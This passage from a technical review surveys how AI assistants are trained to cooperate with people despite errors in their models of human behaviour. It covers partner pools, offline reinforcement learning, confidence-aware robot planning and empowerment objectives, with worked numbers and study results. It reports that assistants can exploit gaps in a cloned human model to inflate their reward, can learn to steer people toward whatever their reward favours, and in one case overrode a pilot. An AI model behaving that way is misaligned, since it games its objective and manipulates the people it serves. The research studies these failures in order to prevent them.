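$$Q(s,a) + c\,\hat{\pi}_H(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average reward found so far after action $a$, $\hat{\pi}_H$ is the clone, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$ in state $s$. The constant $c$ sets how heavily the clone's predictions are weighted. Suppose the search has tried placing a correct block 3 times, with an average reward of 1, and walking on 12 times, with an average reward of 0.2. The clone gives these actions probabilities of 0.05 and 0.6. With $c = 1$, their scores are about 1.05 and 0.38, so the search chooses to place the block. With $c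 = 30$, the scores are about 2.5 and 5.6, so it chooses to walk on.

| $c$ | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with a helper | Built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.28 | 2.61 | 82% | 92% |
| 30 | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| 50 | 1.91 | 2.08 | 65% | 88% |

Laidlaw and colleagues chose 30, which predicts people fairly well and builds at close to their speed. The match in speed is therefore partly a result of tuning, and it is weak evidence of how the model behaves in a situation that only an assistant would create.

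The search made the model slightly worse at predicting people, and the decline was larger for people with a helper (from 1.99 to 2.20) than for people alone (from 1.89 to 1.98). One reason may be that the search assumes the other player will do nothing. A person who sees the helper start on the roof can leave the roof to the helper, but this model's plans don't account for the blocks the helper will place next.

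piKL's advantage in unfamiliar states comes from the known goal and the exact simulator. If an assistant leads the model into a state that no recorded person reached, the search can still find a sensible next block. It is harder to do the same for a chat assistant, where nobody has an exact simulator of what a reply will do for the user.

### Eight models and sixteen people

To check whether an assistant had only learned the quirks of its training partner, Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of eight human models. Three were clones, three were the same clones with search, and two had learned to build without human data. They tested every assistant with every model for 100 games. In most pairings, the assistant reduced the number of blocks the simulated person had to place or break without reducing how much of the house was finished. Assistants trained with the clones that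 used search did best overall, and those trained with the models that had no human data did worst.

This is a stronger test than using a single proxy, but six of the eight models learned from all or part of the same 18 sessions, so they may well share mistakes.

For the study with people, the researchers picked the assistant trained with search and the clone of all sessions. When paired with that clone, it built about 26% of the house and cut the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179. They compared it with an assistant trained by imitation, first of simulated builders and then of a good human helper's moves recorded over nine sessions. The imitation-trained assistant built about 3% of the house, even though the researchers had tried 540 combinations of training settings.

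Sixteen participants each built one house five times. The first build was for practice. In the other four, whose order varied, they worked alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human. They did not know which assistant was which. They needed significantly fewer actions with the trained assistant than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the trained assistant 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7, and the human expert 4.0. Participants were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, the trained assistant often removed similar ones.

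An assistant trained with a human model built from five people's data helped 16 other people build houses it had never seen. This is good evidence that a human model with the right structure can be accurate enough to be useful even when it is trained on little data. But the participants did not try assistants trained with the other human models, so the study does not show how much of the benefit came from adding search to the clone.

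It also doesn't show how large the distribution shift was, because the recorded help came from an expert human player and not from the trained assistant. The 16 participants' sessions with that assistant could be used to measure the shift and as the recordings for a second round of the loop.

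## Can an assistant be trained to work well with a wrong model of people?

The human model will stay wrong somewhere no matter how many sessions a developer records, and the developer usually can't tell where. Several groups have therefore tried to make assistants less sensitive to these errors. Some train the assistant with many different partners. Others keep it close to the situations in the recordings, or have it check during use how well the human model predicts the person it is helping.

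### Many partners instead of one

Training with a variety of partners usually takes two stages:

1. Build a pool of $K$ simulated partners, $\pi_1$ to $\pi_K$, that play differently from each other.
2. Stop training the partners. Then draw one at random for each game and train the assistant to maximize its average score with the pool:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi_k, \pi_R).$$

No partner in the pool has to be an accurate model of a person. If people's play falls within the range the pool covers, an assistant that works well with the whole pool should also work well with them.

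The assistant needs a memory for this, because it has to work out which kind of partner it has. Suppose half of the partners in the pool step aside in a blocked corridor with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. As before, pushing through saves 2.1 timesteps on average with the first kind and loses 3.3 with the second. An assistant that can't tell them apart would lose 0.6 on average by pushing through, so it always waits. With a memory, it can push through at the first meeting and keep doing so at later meetings only if the partner moved that first time. Over 20 meetings, this saves about 8 timesteps on average compared with always waiting.

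A good average over the pool can also hide a bad result with one partner. An assistant that averages 1 point below the best possible score across 32 partners might be 32 points below it with one partner and match it with the rest. A person who plays like that one partner would get poor help.

### Where the variety comes from

Strouse and colleagues call their version Fictitious Co-Play. They wanted the partners in the pool to differ in conventions and skill. Agents that train separately may settle on different conventions, and copies saved earlier in training serve as weaker partners without extra training.

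These weaker copies mattered most when the partner was incompetent. When the partner acted at random, an assistant trained with the copies helped its team deliver 8.6 soups per game, compared with 1.0 for an assistant trained only with the finished agents. Varying the training partners' network size and memory partly made up for leaving out the earlier copies, but added nothing when they were included.

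All of these partners still learned by trying to earn the game's points. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), Yu, Gao and colleagues point out that people may want something else. They describe a kitchen with onions nearby and tomatoes far away. Every self-play partner learned to cook only onion soup, which is faster. An assistant trained with these partners added onions to the pot of a partner who preferred tomatoes, spoiling the soup.

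Their remedy is to give each simulated partner a *hidden reward* of its own,

$$R_w = w \cdot \phi(s, a^H, a^R),$$

where $\phi$ records game events, such as picking up a tomato, and $w$ is a list of randomly chosen weights. The partner learns to maximize $R_w$, while the agent it trains with maximizes the real score. The researchers then discard partners that cause nearly the same events as others. Half of the final pool of 36 consists of ordinary partners that pursue the real score.

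Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it a rational choice. This guarantees little in practice because a reward of zero already meets the condition. A partner that gains nothing from any action has no reason to act differently. The result doesn't show that random weights on a few events will produce human habits, and it doesn't cover people who adapt during a game.

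In experiments with cloned humans as partners, the new assistant did better than its rivals on one floor plan and about as well as the best of them on two. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the clones, whose games covered only a narrow part of the range they saw in human play. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the new assistant scored 278 and the best rival scored 23.

They then divided 60 volunteers among five floor plans. In a free-play stage, the volunteers clearly preferred the new assistant. When asked to score as high as possible, they did about equally well with all the assistants on two simple floor plans, but better with the new assistant on a harder plan. On a floor plan with several recipes, they scored 383 with the new assistant and at most 324 with the others. In the tomato kitchen, only the new assistant ever added a tomato to a pot that already contained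 some. With about 12 people per floor plan, though, individual differences in skill could affect these scores.

### Drawing partners from a generative model

A pool contains a limited number of partners. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, instead train a model that can produce new ones. One network, the encoder, reads a recorded game and compresses a player's style into 16 numbers, called $z$. Another, the decoder, predicts the player's next action from $z$ and the game so far. Training minimizes

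$$-\sum_{t} \log p(a_t \mid z, \text{history}) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \text{game}) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

The first term is the loss that behavior cloning uses. The second term keeps the encoder $q$'s distribution over styles close to a standard normal distribution. $\mathrm{KL}$ measures the difference between the two distributions, and $\beta$ sets the term's weight. A developer can then draw a random $z$ from the normal distribution before each game, and the decoder plays as a partner with that style.

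The recordings can come from simulated agents, people or both. When both are used, the model first learns from 100,000 simulated games. The researchers then encode the few human recordings, average the resulting $z$ values, draw new partners from around that average, and train the model a little further on the human games.

The assistants were tested with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a harder variant, Multi-strategy Counter, which also has tomatoes and where one wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. The table shows average scores with people.

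| What the assistant trained with | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned human | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Self-play agents saved at three stages | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| A pool trained to act as variously as possible | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generative model of that varied pool | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Generative model of human recordings | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generative model of the varied pool, adjusted to human recordings | 91.1 | 93.1 |

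Training with the generative model usually worked better than training directly with the partners it learned from, but the model couldn't supply strategies those partners lacked. The partners in another pool, made with a method called CoMeDi, never learned to use tomatoes. An assistant trained with this pool scored 27.1 in Multi-strategy Counter, and one trained with a generative model of the pool reached only 34.7.

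According to the paper, the adjusted version beat the strongest rival method by 60% on one floor plan and 43% on the other. The leads calculated from the paper's scores are only 20% and 9%, and the lead over the clone-trained assistant in Multi-strategy Counter is not statistically significant (p = 0.43).

### Results from 2026

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* creates variety by making simulated partners avoid certain situations. The program picks a state $\tilde{s}$ from earlier games and lowers the partner's reward as the game gets closer to it:

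$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t - \frac{\alpha}{\lVert s_{t+1} - \tilde{s} \rVert + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A partner that must avoid one passage, for example, learns to deliver soup by another route. The assistant trains half the time with such partners and half with copies of itself. It earns the ordinary reward and isn't told which state its partner is avoiding.

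If the program blocks a state that the task requires, such as picking up a plate, the partner becomes useless. The program therefore estimates how much blocking each state lowers the expected score, and gradually learns to block the states that lower it most less often. By the end of training, if blocking one state lowers the expected score by 3 points more than blocking another, the program blocks it about a twentieth as often ($e^{-3} \approx 0.05$).

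This assistant ranked first with both a human proxy and 40 participants. With people, it also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for smooth teamwork. The researchers tested the parts of the method only with simulated partners. In Counter Circuit, the full method scored 168 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 38 without the partners that avoid states and 69 without the copies of itself.

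Zhang and colleagues vary the kitchens along with the partners. They train a pool of partners by self-play in randomly generated kitchens and save each partner at three stages of training. Then they train the assistant with these partners in such kitchens. The assistant also has to predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's actions.

A simple classifier could estimate from the assistant's internal state how much training its partner had received, and the estimate improved as the game went on. The assistant also adjusted its play to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but took it to another pot if its partner was unskilled, to be sure of finishing at least one soup.

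This assistant did best in the study with 73 people, who also found it less frustrating than its rivals. Yet its pool of partners was less varied than CoMeDi's. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each pool differed, using the earlier formula for disagreement between cloned models, and their own pool averaged 0.299 to CoMeDi's 0.429. Measured variety in the pool is therefore a poor guide to how good the resulting assistant will be, although the varied kitchens may explain the result here.

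Two further studies from 2026 have not yet shown how well people do with their assistants. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, use a game in which two players land a spacecraft together, one with the main engine and the other with the side thrusters. Their simulated partners have human limits. They receive information about the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to act, and miss changes in speed or tilt too small for a person to notice. Assistants trained with these partners matched the best rival methods when paired with unfamiliar simulated partners, and a study with people is planned.

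*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) addresses a different weakness. An assistant can learn a set of skills without linking them to what its partner does. The method rewards skills for looking alike with similar partners and for being distinct from each other. The paper reports better results than rival methods in tests with simulated partners and cloned proxies.

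| Study | Source of variety | Tested with people | Tested only with simulated partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | Training stages | 114 people, five floor plans | Randomly acting partners |
| Yu and colleagues | Random preferences | 60 people, five floor plans | Scripted partners with strong habits |
| Liang and colleagues | Generative model | 80 people, two floor plans | Four other floor plans |
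| State blocking | Situations to avoid | 40 people, five floor plans | Contribution of each part |
| Zhang and colleagues | Training stages and kitchens | 73 people, two floor plans | Three other floor plans and 100 new kitchens |
| Simmons and colleagues | Human limits | Not yet | All results so far |

### Does training need a human model at all?

Researchers disagree about whether assistants should train with human models or whether varied training partners are enough. Strouse and colleagues argue that an assistant can do without human data, which is expensive to collect and raises privacy concerns. Their assistant outperformed the clone-trained one when paired with people. The state-blocking assistant and Zhang and colleagues' assistant also ranked first with people, and neither was trained on human recordings, but neither study included a clone-trained assistant for comparison.

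Liang and colleagues found that the better way to train an assistant depends on the kitchen. Their clone-trained assistant scored lower than the one trained with the varied pool in Counter Circuit (53.5 against 76.2) but higher in Multi-strategy Counter (85.3 against 64.0). They think human data becomes more useful as the number of possible strategies grows. A plausible reason is that recordings show which strategies people use, whereas a pool may miss a common one, as CoMeDi's pool missed strategies that use tomatoes.

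Each side may have beaten a weak version of the other's method. Strouse and colleagues' clones learned from very little data. Liang and colleagues tested Strouse and colleagues' method with eight self-play agents instead of 32, and it came last in Counter Circuit. Neither result shows how a good clone would compare with a large pool of self-play agents.

The last rows of Liang and colleagues' table give a rough idea of how much human recordings help beyond variety alone. Adjusting the generative model to the recordings raised the score from 81.1 to 91.1 in Counter Circuit and from 88.3 to 93.1 in Multi-strategy Counter. Based on the published standard errors, the first gain is probably real and the second could be chance.

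Methods that use no human data in training still depend on knowledge of people. Yu and colleagues had to choose which game events a person might care about, and Simmons and colleagues took their delays from laboratory studies of reaction times. Strouse and colleagues decided which agents to try with people by testing them with simulated partners, including one cloned from human play. So the practical question is often how to use a small amount of human data. It can be used to build a training partner, to choose among finished assistants, or to steer a pool of training partners toward human play.

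The case for doing without human data is also weaker outside games. In a kitchen game, self-play can produce skilled partners without recordings of people because there is a score to maximize. Chat assistants have no such score, and their simulated users are language models that learned from human text. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, fine-tuning on real users' messages helped much more than giving role-playing users varied personalities.

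### Staying near the data

Instead of preparing the assistant for many kinds of people, a developer can discourage it from relying on predictions that have no data behind them. The side-by-side argument about compounding errors suggests how. Let $\epsilon(s)$ be the chance that the model acts differently from the person in state $s$, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost. With no discounting,

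$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r_t - u\,\epsilon(s_t)\big)\right],$$

where the expectation is over games with the model. An assistant that maximizes the right side can't profit from the model's mistakes, because its score with the person is at least as high as this penalized score.

In the onion example, the model was wrong 2% of the time when the counter was clear and 60% of the time when an onion was on it. If a wrong action loses at most 5 points, the penalty is 0.1 points per timestep with a clear counter and 3 points with an onion there. Seven timesteps with an onion on the counter therefore add up to a 21-point penalty, more than the 20 points a soup is worth.

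The guarantee holds only if the estimate of $\epsilon(s)$ isn't too low, but nobody can measure $\epsilon(s)$ in unfamiliar states. Developers can use disagreement among several cloned models instead, but a mistake that all of them share would not be penalized.

Similar penalties are common in *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent from a fixed set of recordings without letting it try actions itself. Some methods subtract an estimate of uncertainty from the reward. Conservative Q-learning (Kumar et al., 2020) lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the recordings.

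A developer can also keep the assistant's own behavior close to that of a recorded human partner. Let $\tau(a \mid s)$ be the probability that such a partner takes action $a$. If the assistant gives up $\lambda$ points of reward per unit of difference from $\tau$, measured by the $\mathrm{KL}$ term above, its best policy at a single decision is

$$\pi_R(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \tau(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

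The human partner in the onion example left an onion on a clear counter with probability 0.0035. Suppose that doing so is worth 4 points more than the alternative. The assistant then does it with probability 2.5% when $\lambda = 2$, about 16% when $\lambda = 1$, and about 91% when $\lambda = 0.5$. If no recorded partner ever did it, $\tau$ is zero and the assistant never will, however useful it would be. piKL makes a similar compromise when modeling the person.

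### New behavior from old recordings

An assistant that stays near its training data can still do more than copy it. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained assistants on recordings of people working with each other. They found that existing offline methods can join pieces of different recordings, which they call *stitching*, to learn ways of influencing people that no recording shows.

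One of their examples is an assistant that puts a plate next to a person so that the person will serve the soup. Suppose that in some recordings, a player put a plate down beside a partner, who picked it up half of the time, but no soup was ready. In others, players holding a plate near a finished soup went on to earn 16 points on average. No recording contains the whole sequence. The method first learns that holding a plate near a finished soup is worth 16 points, then that putting a plate beside the partner leads to that situation half of the time, so it values that action at 8 points. If fetching the plate itself is worth only 5 points, the assistant puts it beside the person.

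Data support each step, but the conclusion can still be wrong. The partners in the recordings may have picked up the plates because they had already decided to serve, in which case a plate from the assistant would have less effect. Tang and colleagues found this problem in models of drivers, and a penalty on rare actions doesn't remove it. An assistant that has learned to influence people can also steer them toward whatever its reward favors, even if they would rather do something else.

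### The cost of caution

A strong penalty on unfamiliar states also prevents useful help. In the onion example, a person picks up an onion from the counter with probability 0.7 per timestep. If each pickup saves 4 timesteps, an onion saves an average of 2.8 timesteps for each timestep it lies on the counter. The total penalty also grows in proportion to that time. The assistant therefore passes onions as often as it would without a penalty if the penalty per timestep is worth less than 2.8 timesteps, and never passes any if it is worth more.

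A limit works more gradually. The developer could require that onions lie on the counter at most ten times as often as in the recordings, which is 5% of the time instead of 30%, but the person would then get a sixth of the help. Such caution loses little help only if most of the useful help keeps people in familiar situations.

Whether it is worth the cost depends on how often the model is right where it has no data. Take several unfamiliar situations like the corridor, in each of which the model predicts that pushing through will save 2.1 timesteps. If the prediction is right in a fraction $f$ of them and the assistant loses 3.3 timesteps in the others, acting on the model gains

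$$2.1f - 3.3(1 - f) = 5.4f - 3.3$$

timesteps on average. This is positive when $f$ is above 61%. A developer with a fairly reliable model should let the assistant act, and one with a poor model should hold it back, but the recordings don't show which kind of model it is.

Even at $f = 50\%$, never trying to push through is a mistake if a failed attempt does little harm and the situation recurs. As with the partner pool, the assistant can push through once and keep doing so only if the person moved, which saves about 8 timesteps over 20 meetings. A permanent penalty rules out that attempt, but it is the better choice if one failure can injure someone or ruin their dinner.

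### Checking the model against the person

An assistant can adjust its level of caution to how well its model is predicting the current person, rather than fixing that level in advance. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues did this in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), with a small quadcopter flying through a room where a person was walking.

The quadcopter's model assumes the person is walking to a known goal by a short route. It uses the Boltzmann formula from the previous section, with $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$, to assign a probability $P(a \mid s; \beta)$ to each step $a$.

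Fisac and colleagues use $\beta$ to measure how much the model can currently be trusted, not how consistently the person pursues a goal. The person may be acting sensibly but heading for a different goal, or walking around spilled coffee that is missing from the quadcopter's model. In either case, a low $\beta$ fits their movements better.

The quadcopter keeps a probability $b(\beta)$ for each of about ten values of $\beta$, and after every step the person takes, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

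$$b_{t+1}(\beta) = \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t; \beta)\, b_t(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(a_t \mid s_t; \beta')\, b_t(\beta')}.$$

A small example shows how fast this works. Suppose the person is 5 meters from the goal and takes steps of 1 meter in one of four directions. $Q$ is minus the length of the step and the distance that remains after it. Going toward the goal therefore has $Q = -5$, going left or right about $-6.1$, and going back $-7$. With just two possible values of $\beta$, the formula gives:

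| Step | Probability if $\beta = 3$ | Probability if $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the goal | 92.9% | 27.7% |
| Left | 3.4% | 24.8% |
| Right | 3.4% | 24.8% |
| Back | 0.2% | 22.7% |

The quadcopter begins with a probability of 0.8 that $\beta = 3$ and 0.2 that $\beta = 0.1$. Then the person steps left. The probability of the low value becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.248}{0.2 \times 0.248 + 0.8 \times 0.034} \approx 0.64.$$

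For a person in the same position, the predicted chance of a step toward the goal falls from 80% to 51%. The quadcopter's predictions include many more possible paths, and it keeps a greater distance. If the person then starts walking toward the goal again, two steps lower the probability of $\beta = 0.1$ to about 14%. This calculation treats both steps as starting from the same position.

With this update alone, a long run of predictable behavior would make the quadcopter overconfident. After 20 steps toward the goal, the person would have to sidestep 13 times in a row before the low value became the more likely one. Fisac and colleagues therefore move the probabilities a little toward equality between updates, so that older observations count for less. With a 5% move each time, two sidesteps would be enough in this example.

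The quadcopter then looks for an efficient path with at most a 1% predicted chance of collision. If it accepted no risk, it could barely move, because the model gives some probability to nearly every position the person could reach. Fisac and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and *liveness*, the ability to get anything done. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) is a later example of work on this approach.

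Unlike a fixed penalty, this kind of caution reduces performance little while the model predicts the person well. But the quadcopter detects a failure only after the person has done something surprising, so it can't detect in advance that its own plan is about to create an unfamiliar state. A low $\beta$ makes the prediction vaguer but doesn't correct the model, which still doesn't account for the puddle the person is walking around.

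Fisac and colleagues assume that the person doesn't react to the quadcopter. This assumption suits a small drone that tries to stay out of the way, but it suits an assistant less well, because much of an assistant's purpose is to change what the person does next. The quadcopter can also fly further away to be safe when it is unsure. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can deliver a soup alone, an assistant that keeps its distance prevents any soup from being delivered.

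## Does an assistant that aims to increase a person's control avoid the problem?

Some researchers want assistants to increase a person's control over what happens next instead of guessing the person's goal. If heavy boxes block a hallway, such an assistant moves them without needing to know where the person is going. The usual measure of control is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. But several versions of this measure still depend on how the person behaves. If the assistant uses a model trained to imitate the person, these versions can reward it for gaps in what the model has learned.

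### Control a person could have and control a person uses

Let $A$ be the person's next $T$ actions and $S_T$ the state that follows. The *mutual information* $I(A; S_T \mid s)$ is the number of bits that the resulting state reveals about the actions. It is zero if the person's choices make no difference. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define empowerment as the highest value that any way of choosing actions could give:

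$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A \mid s)} I(A; S_T \mid s).$$

Information theorists call this maximum a *channel capacity*. If a person has four options that reliably lead to four different outcomes, the capacity is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If two of the options lead to the same outcome, three outcomes remain and the capacity is about 1.58 bits.

This calculation does not use the person's habits. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that the maximizing way of choosing is used only to score the state, not to predict what anyone will do.

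Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure influence under the person's actual policy instead:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $s^+$ is the state a random number of timesteps later, with the person and the assistant both acting as usual. This quantity is called *effective empowerment*. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls the capacity version *potential empowerment*. In a single decision where each option leads to a different outcome, effective empowerment is the entropy of the person's choice. It is 2 bits if they choose each of four options equally often and zero if they always choose the same one.

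The two measures can favor different situations even if the designer knows the person perfectly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, and a simulated person who always took the best action for one of five goals. In just 58% of the environments, the state with the highest capacity was also the one where the person's behavior had the most influence. Capacity can also count influence that is of no use to the person. In another of their examples, an assistant scores 9 bits for giving a person seven switches that serve none of their goals, and 3.7 bits for letting them reach any goal they might have. Better data about people would not fix that, because the capacity formula does not include their goals.

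### Where a human model comes back in

| Version | What the designer needs to know | Where errors about people enter |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, known dynamics | Which moves the person can make and where each leads | Only if the list of moves is wrong |
| Capacity, dynamics learned from recordings | The same, estimated from what people did | Options that people rarely took |
| Effective empowerment | Also how often the person takes each option | Situations that the recordings don't cover |
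| Power to reach goals | How the person would act for each possible goal | Situations and goals that the recordings don't cover |

Learned dynamics cause trouble because capacity depends on every option, including those people rarely use. If people take one option 97% of the time and three others 1% each, 100 recorded visits have only about a 25% chance of containing all four. Small samples can also make options look more distinct than they are. If two options each lead to outcome X or Y with equal chance, choosing between them changes nothing. But if the recordings contain one try of each, the results will differ half the time, and a model fitted to those differing results would show 1 bit of control where there is none. An assistant that looks for high scores will tend to find states where control is overestimated in this way.

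The same problem arises in research on an agent's control over its own environment. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, note that one earlier estimator works only with enough coverage of action sequences in high-empowerment states. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates empowerment from fixed recordings and adds small random changes to the recorded actions, so that the model learns from the kind of slightly noisy actions it must later evaluate. This helps with small deviations from the recordings but not with options nobody tried.

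Effective empowerment depends on the person's policy, which determines both how varied the current action is and what the person does between now and $s^+$. If a clone supplies these later actions, its errors can compound before the current action's influence is measured.

Measures of a person's power to reach goals require even more modeling. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) scores a state by how likely the person would be to reach each goal if they pursued it, but does not cover how to train the necessary world model. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a high enough score of this kind guarantees the modeled person a minimum of real influence. The guarantee applies to the real person only to the extent that the model is accurate. In a related method from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025),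 the robot predicts each person's behavior before it chooses its own policy, so the prediction can't account for how people adjust to that policy.

### A clone that guesses looks like a person with many options

Suppose the assistant can bring about a new situation with four options, each with its own outcome. The recordings contain nothing like it, and the cloned person picks at random. A real person would take one option 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The effective empowerment is then

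$$\text{clone: } 4 \times 0.25 \times \log_2 4 = 2 \text{ bits},$$

$$\text{person: } 0.97 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.97} + 3 \times 0.01 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.01} \approx 0.24 \text{ bits}.$$

The assistant could also leave the person in a familiar situation with two options, each of which the person and the clone choose half the time. An assistant trained with the clone will create the new situation instead, because doing so raises its reward from 1 bit to 2. The quantity it is supposed to increase falls from 1 bit to 0.24.

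This is model exploitation, and it is easier here than in the cooking game. A clone that acts at random in that game usually delivers fewer soups, so the assistant often has a reason to avoid situations unfamiliar to the clone. When the reward is effective empowerment, random choices among distinct outcomes earn the maximum score, so the assistant has a reason to seek out unfamiliar situations whether or not they help anyone.

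The real person's figure is only 0.24 bits because they mostly want the same one of the four options, although all four are open to them. The capacity is 2 bits for both the clone and the person, so an assistant that maximizes capacity with known dynamics would also create the new situation, without making any mistake about the person. Whether the person is better off there depends on what the four options are, which neither measure reflects.

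Averaging several clones to get a safer prediction can make things worse, because it raises the prediction's entropy by the amount the clones disagree, the $U(s)$ defined earlier. If four clones each predict a different option with certainty, each prediction has 0 bits of entropy, but their average has 2, all from disagreement. The assistant then earns a bonus for reaching states where the clones disagree. Subtracting $U(s)$ from the reward cancels this bonus, with the usual drawbacks of caution, but it does nothing if every clone gives all options equal probability, because then they agree.

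A clone can also be overconfident. Suppose it gives one option a probability of 99.7% and the other three 0.1% each, while real people take all four equally often. The situation then scores about 0.03 bits under the clone's probabilities and 2 bits under the real ones. The assistant therefore chooses the familiar situation worth 1 bit, and people never reach the one where they would have had the most influence. Refitting the clone won't correct the error, as with the corridor where the assistant always waits.

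### Who stood in for the person

| Study | Measure of control | Partner or data in training | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, 2020 | Spread of end positions after random moves | A simulated pilot, then each participant | 20, in training and testing |
| Myers and colleagues, 2024 | Effective empowerment | In the cooking game, a cloned cook | None |
| Ellis and colleagues, 2025 | How surprising the next text is to a language model | Programs written by a language model | 18, in testing only |

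Du and colleagues came closest to avoiding a human model. In a small grid world, a simulated person walked toward a goal, and the assistant moved blocks out of the way. It estimated empowerment by trying out 1,000 sequences of moves and counting the distinct end states. It was given the person's possible moves, which were steps onto any free neighboring square, but not their goal. When blocks surrounded the person, this assistant got them to the goal in every trial. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates succeeded in 55% of trials when the true goal was not among them. When the true goal was among them, it always succeeded, in about half as many steps as the empowerment assistant (2.6 against 4.8). The result shows how an assistant can gain from not relying on a wrong assumption about the person, although a wrong list of goals is not distribution shift.

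In a second experiment, a person and a copilot program steered the same simulated spacecraft, but the copilot could not see the landing site. Its reward included a bonus for states from which ten sequences of random moves ended in widely different positions. Computing this bonus again requires no model of the pilot, but the copilot still practiced for 500 episodes with a simulated pilot that repeated its previous action 85% of the time. It then continued training while each participant played 50 episodes with it. People landed 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with an otherwise identical one trained without the bonus. Because the copilot also trained with its actual user, the study can't show how it would have done after training only with the simulated pilot. Too much weight on the bonus made the copilot hover and override the pilot, which a better model of people would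 not have fixed.

Myers and colleagues say their method doesn't assume a human model. It trains networks to estimate how much more likely a future state becomes once the person's action is known, and rewards the assistant for increasing this influence. In the cooking game, however, a behavior-cloned cook played the person's part in every game the assistant learned from. The program kept collecting new games as the assistant changed, which kept its estimates up to date for the clone but not for people.

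The assistant scored 91 in Cramped Room and 72 in Asymmetric Advantages, compared with 69 and 59 for an assistant that moved at random. Those scores also come from games with a simulated cook, and the paper lists the lack of tests with real people as a limitation. The proof that links effective empowerment to the person's reward assumes that people favor actions that serve their goals, as in the Boltzmann formula. A clone that picks actions at random in a new situation breaks that assumption.

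In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) also trained assistants to increase a simulated user's effective empowerment, mainly to study how this can reduce a bystander's influence. The user's policy was fixed throughout, and the researchers note that real people may adapt.

### Code assistants that leave the decisions to people

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that complete a programmer's code. Effective empowerment can't exceed the entropy of the person's next action, so text that is easy to predict gives the person little influence. The assistant should write that text and stop where a real decision begins. For each training program, the method takes the longest continuation that satisfies

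$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\text{continuation} \mid \text{code so far}) < \eta,$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is a language model that stands in for the person and $\eta$ is a threshold. At the value used in the simulations, $\eta = 0.32$, the model has to give the continuation a probability of at least 80%.

The left side measures how surprised the model is, and the model can be surprised because people differ or because it doesn't know the kind of code. On average,

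$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 \hat{\pi}\big] = \mathcal{H}(\pi_H) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_H \,\|\, \hat{\pi}).$$

If 97% of programmers write a step the same way, an accurate model assigns the common version 0.04 bits of surprise, so the assistant learns to write it. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over four versions assigns 2 bits, of which 0.24 come from real variation among programmers and 1.76 from the model's error, so the assistant learns to stop. The person then has to type something obvious, which is a much milder failure than being led into strange situations. An overconfident model does more damage. If programmers choose evenly among four versions but the model gives one of them nearly all the probability, a quarter of the training programs will contain that version, and from these the assistant learns to keep writing past the point where programmers' choices differ.

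The training data were 4,138 solutions by Google's Gemma-3-27B, with no human-written programs. The untrained assistant model served as $\hat{\pi}$. When Gemma also played the programmer on 554 test problems, the trained assistants led to more correct programs than any of the alternatives. The same was true when a different language model played the programmer, which makes it less likely that the assistants had only learned Gemma's quirks.

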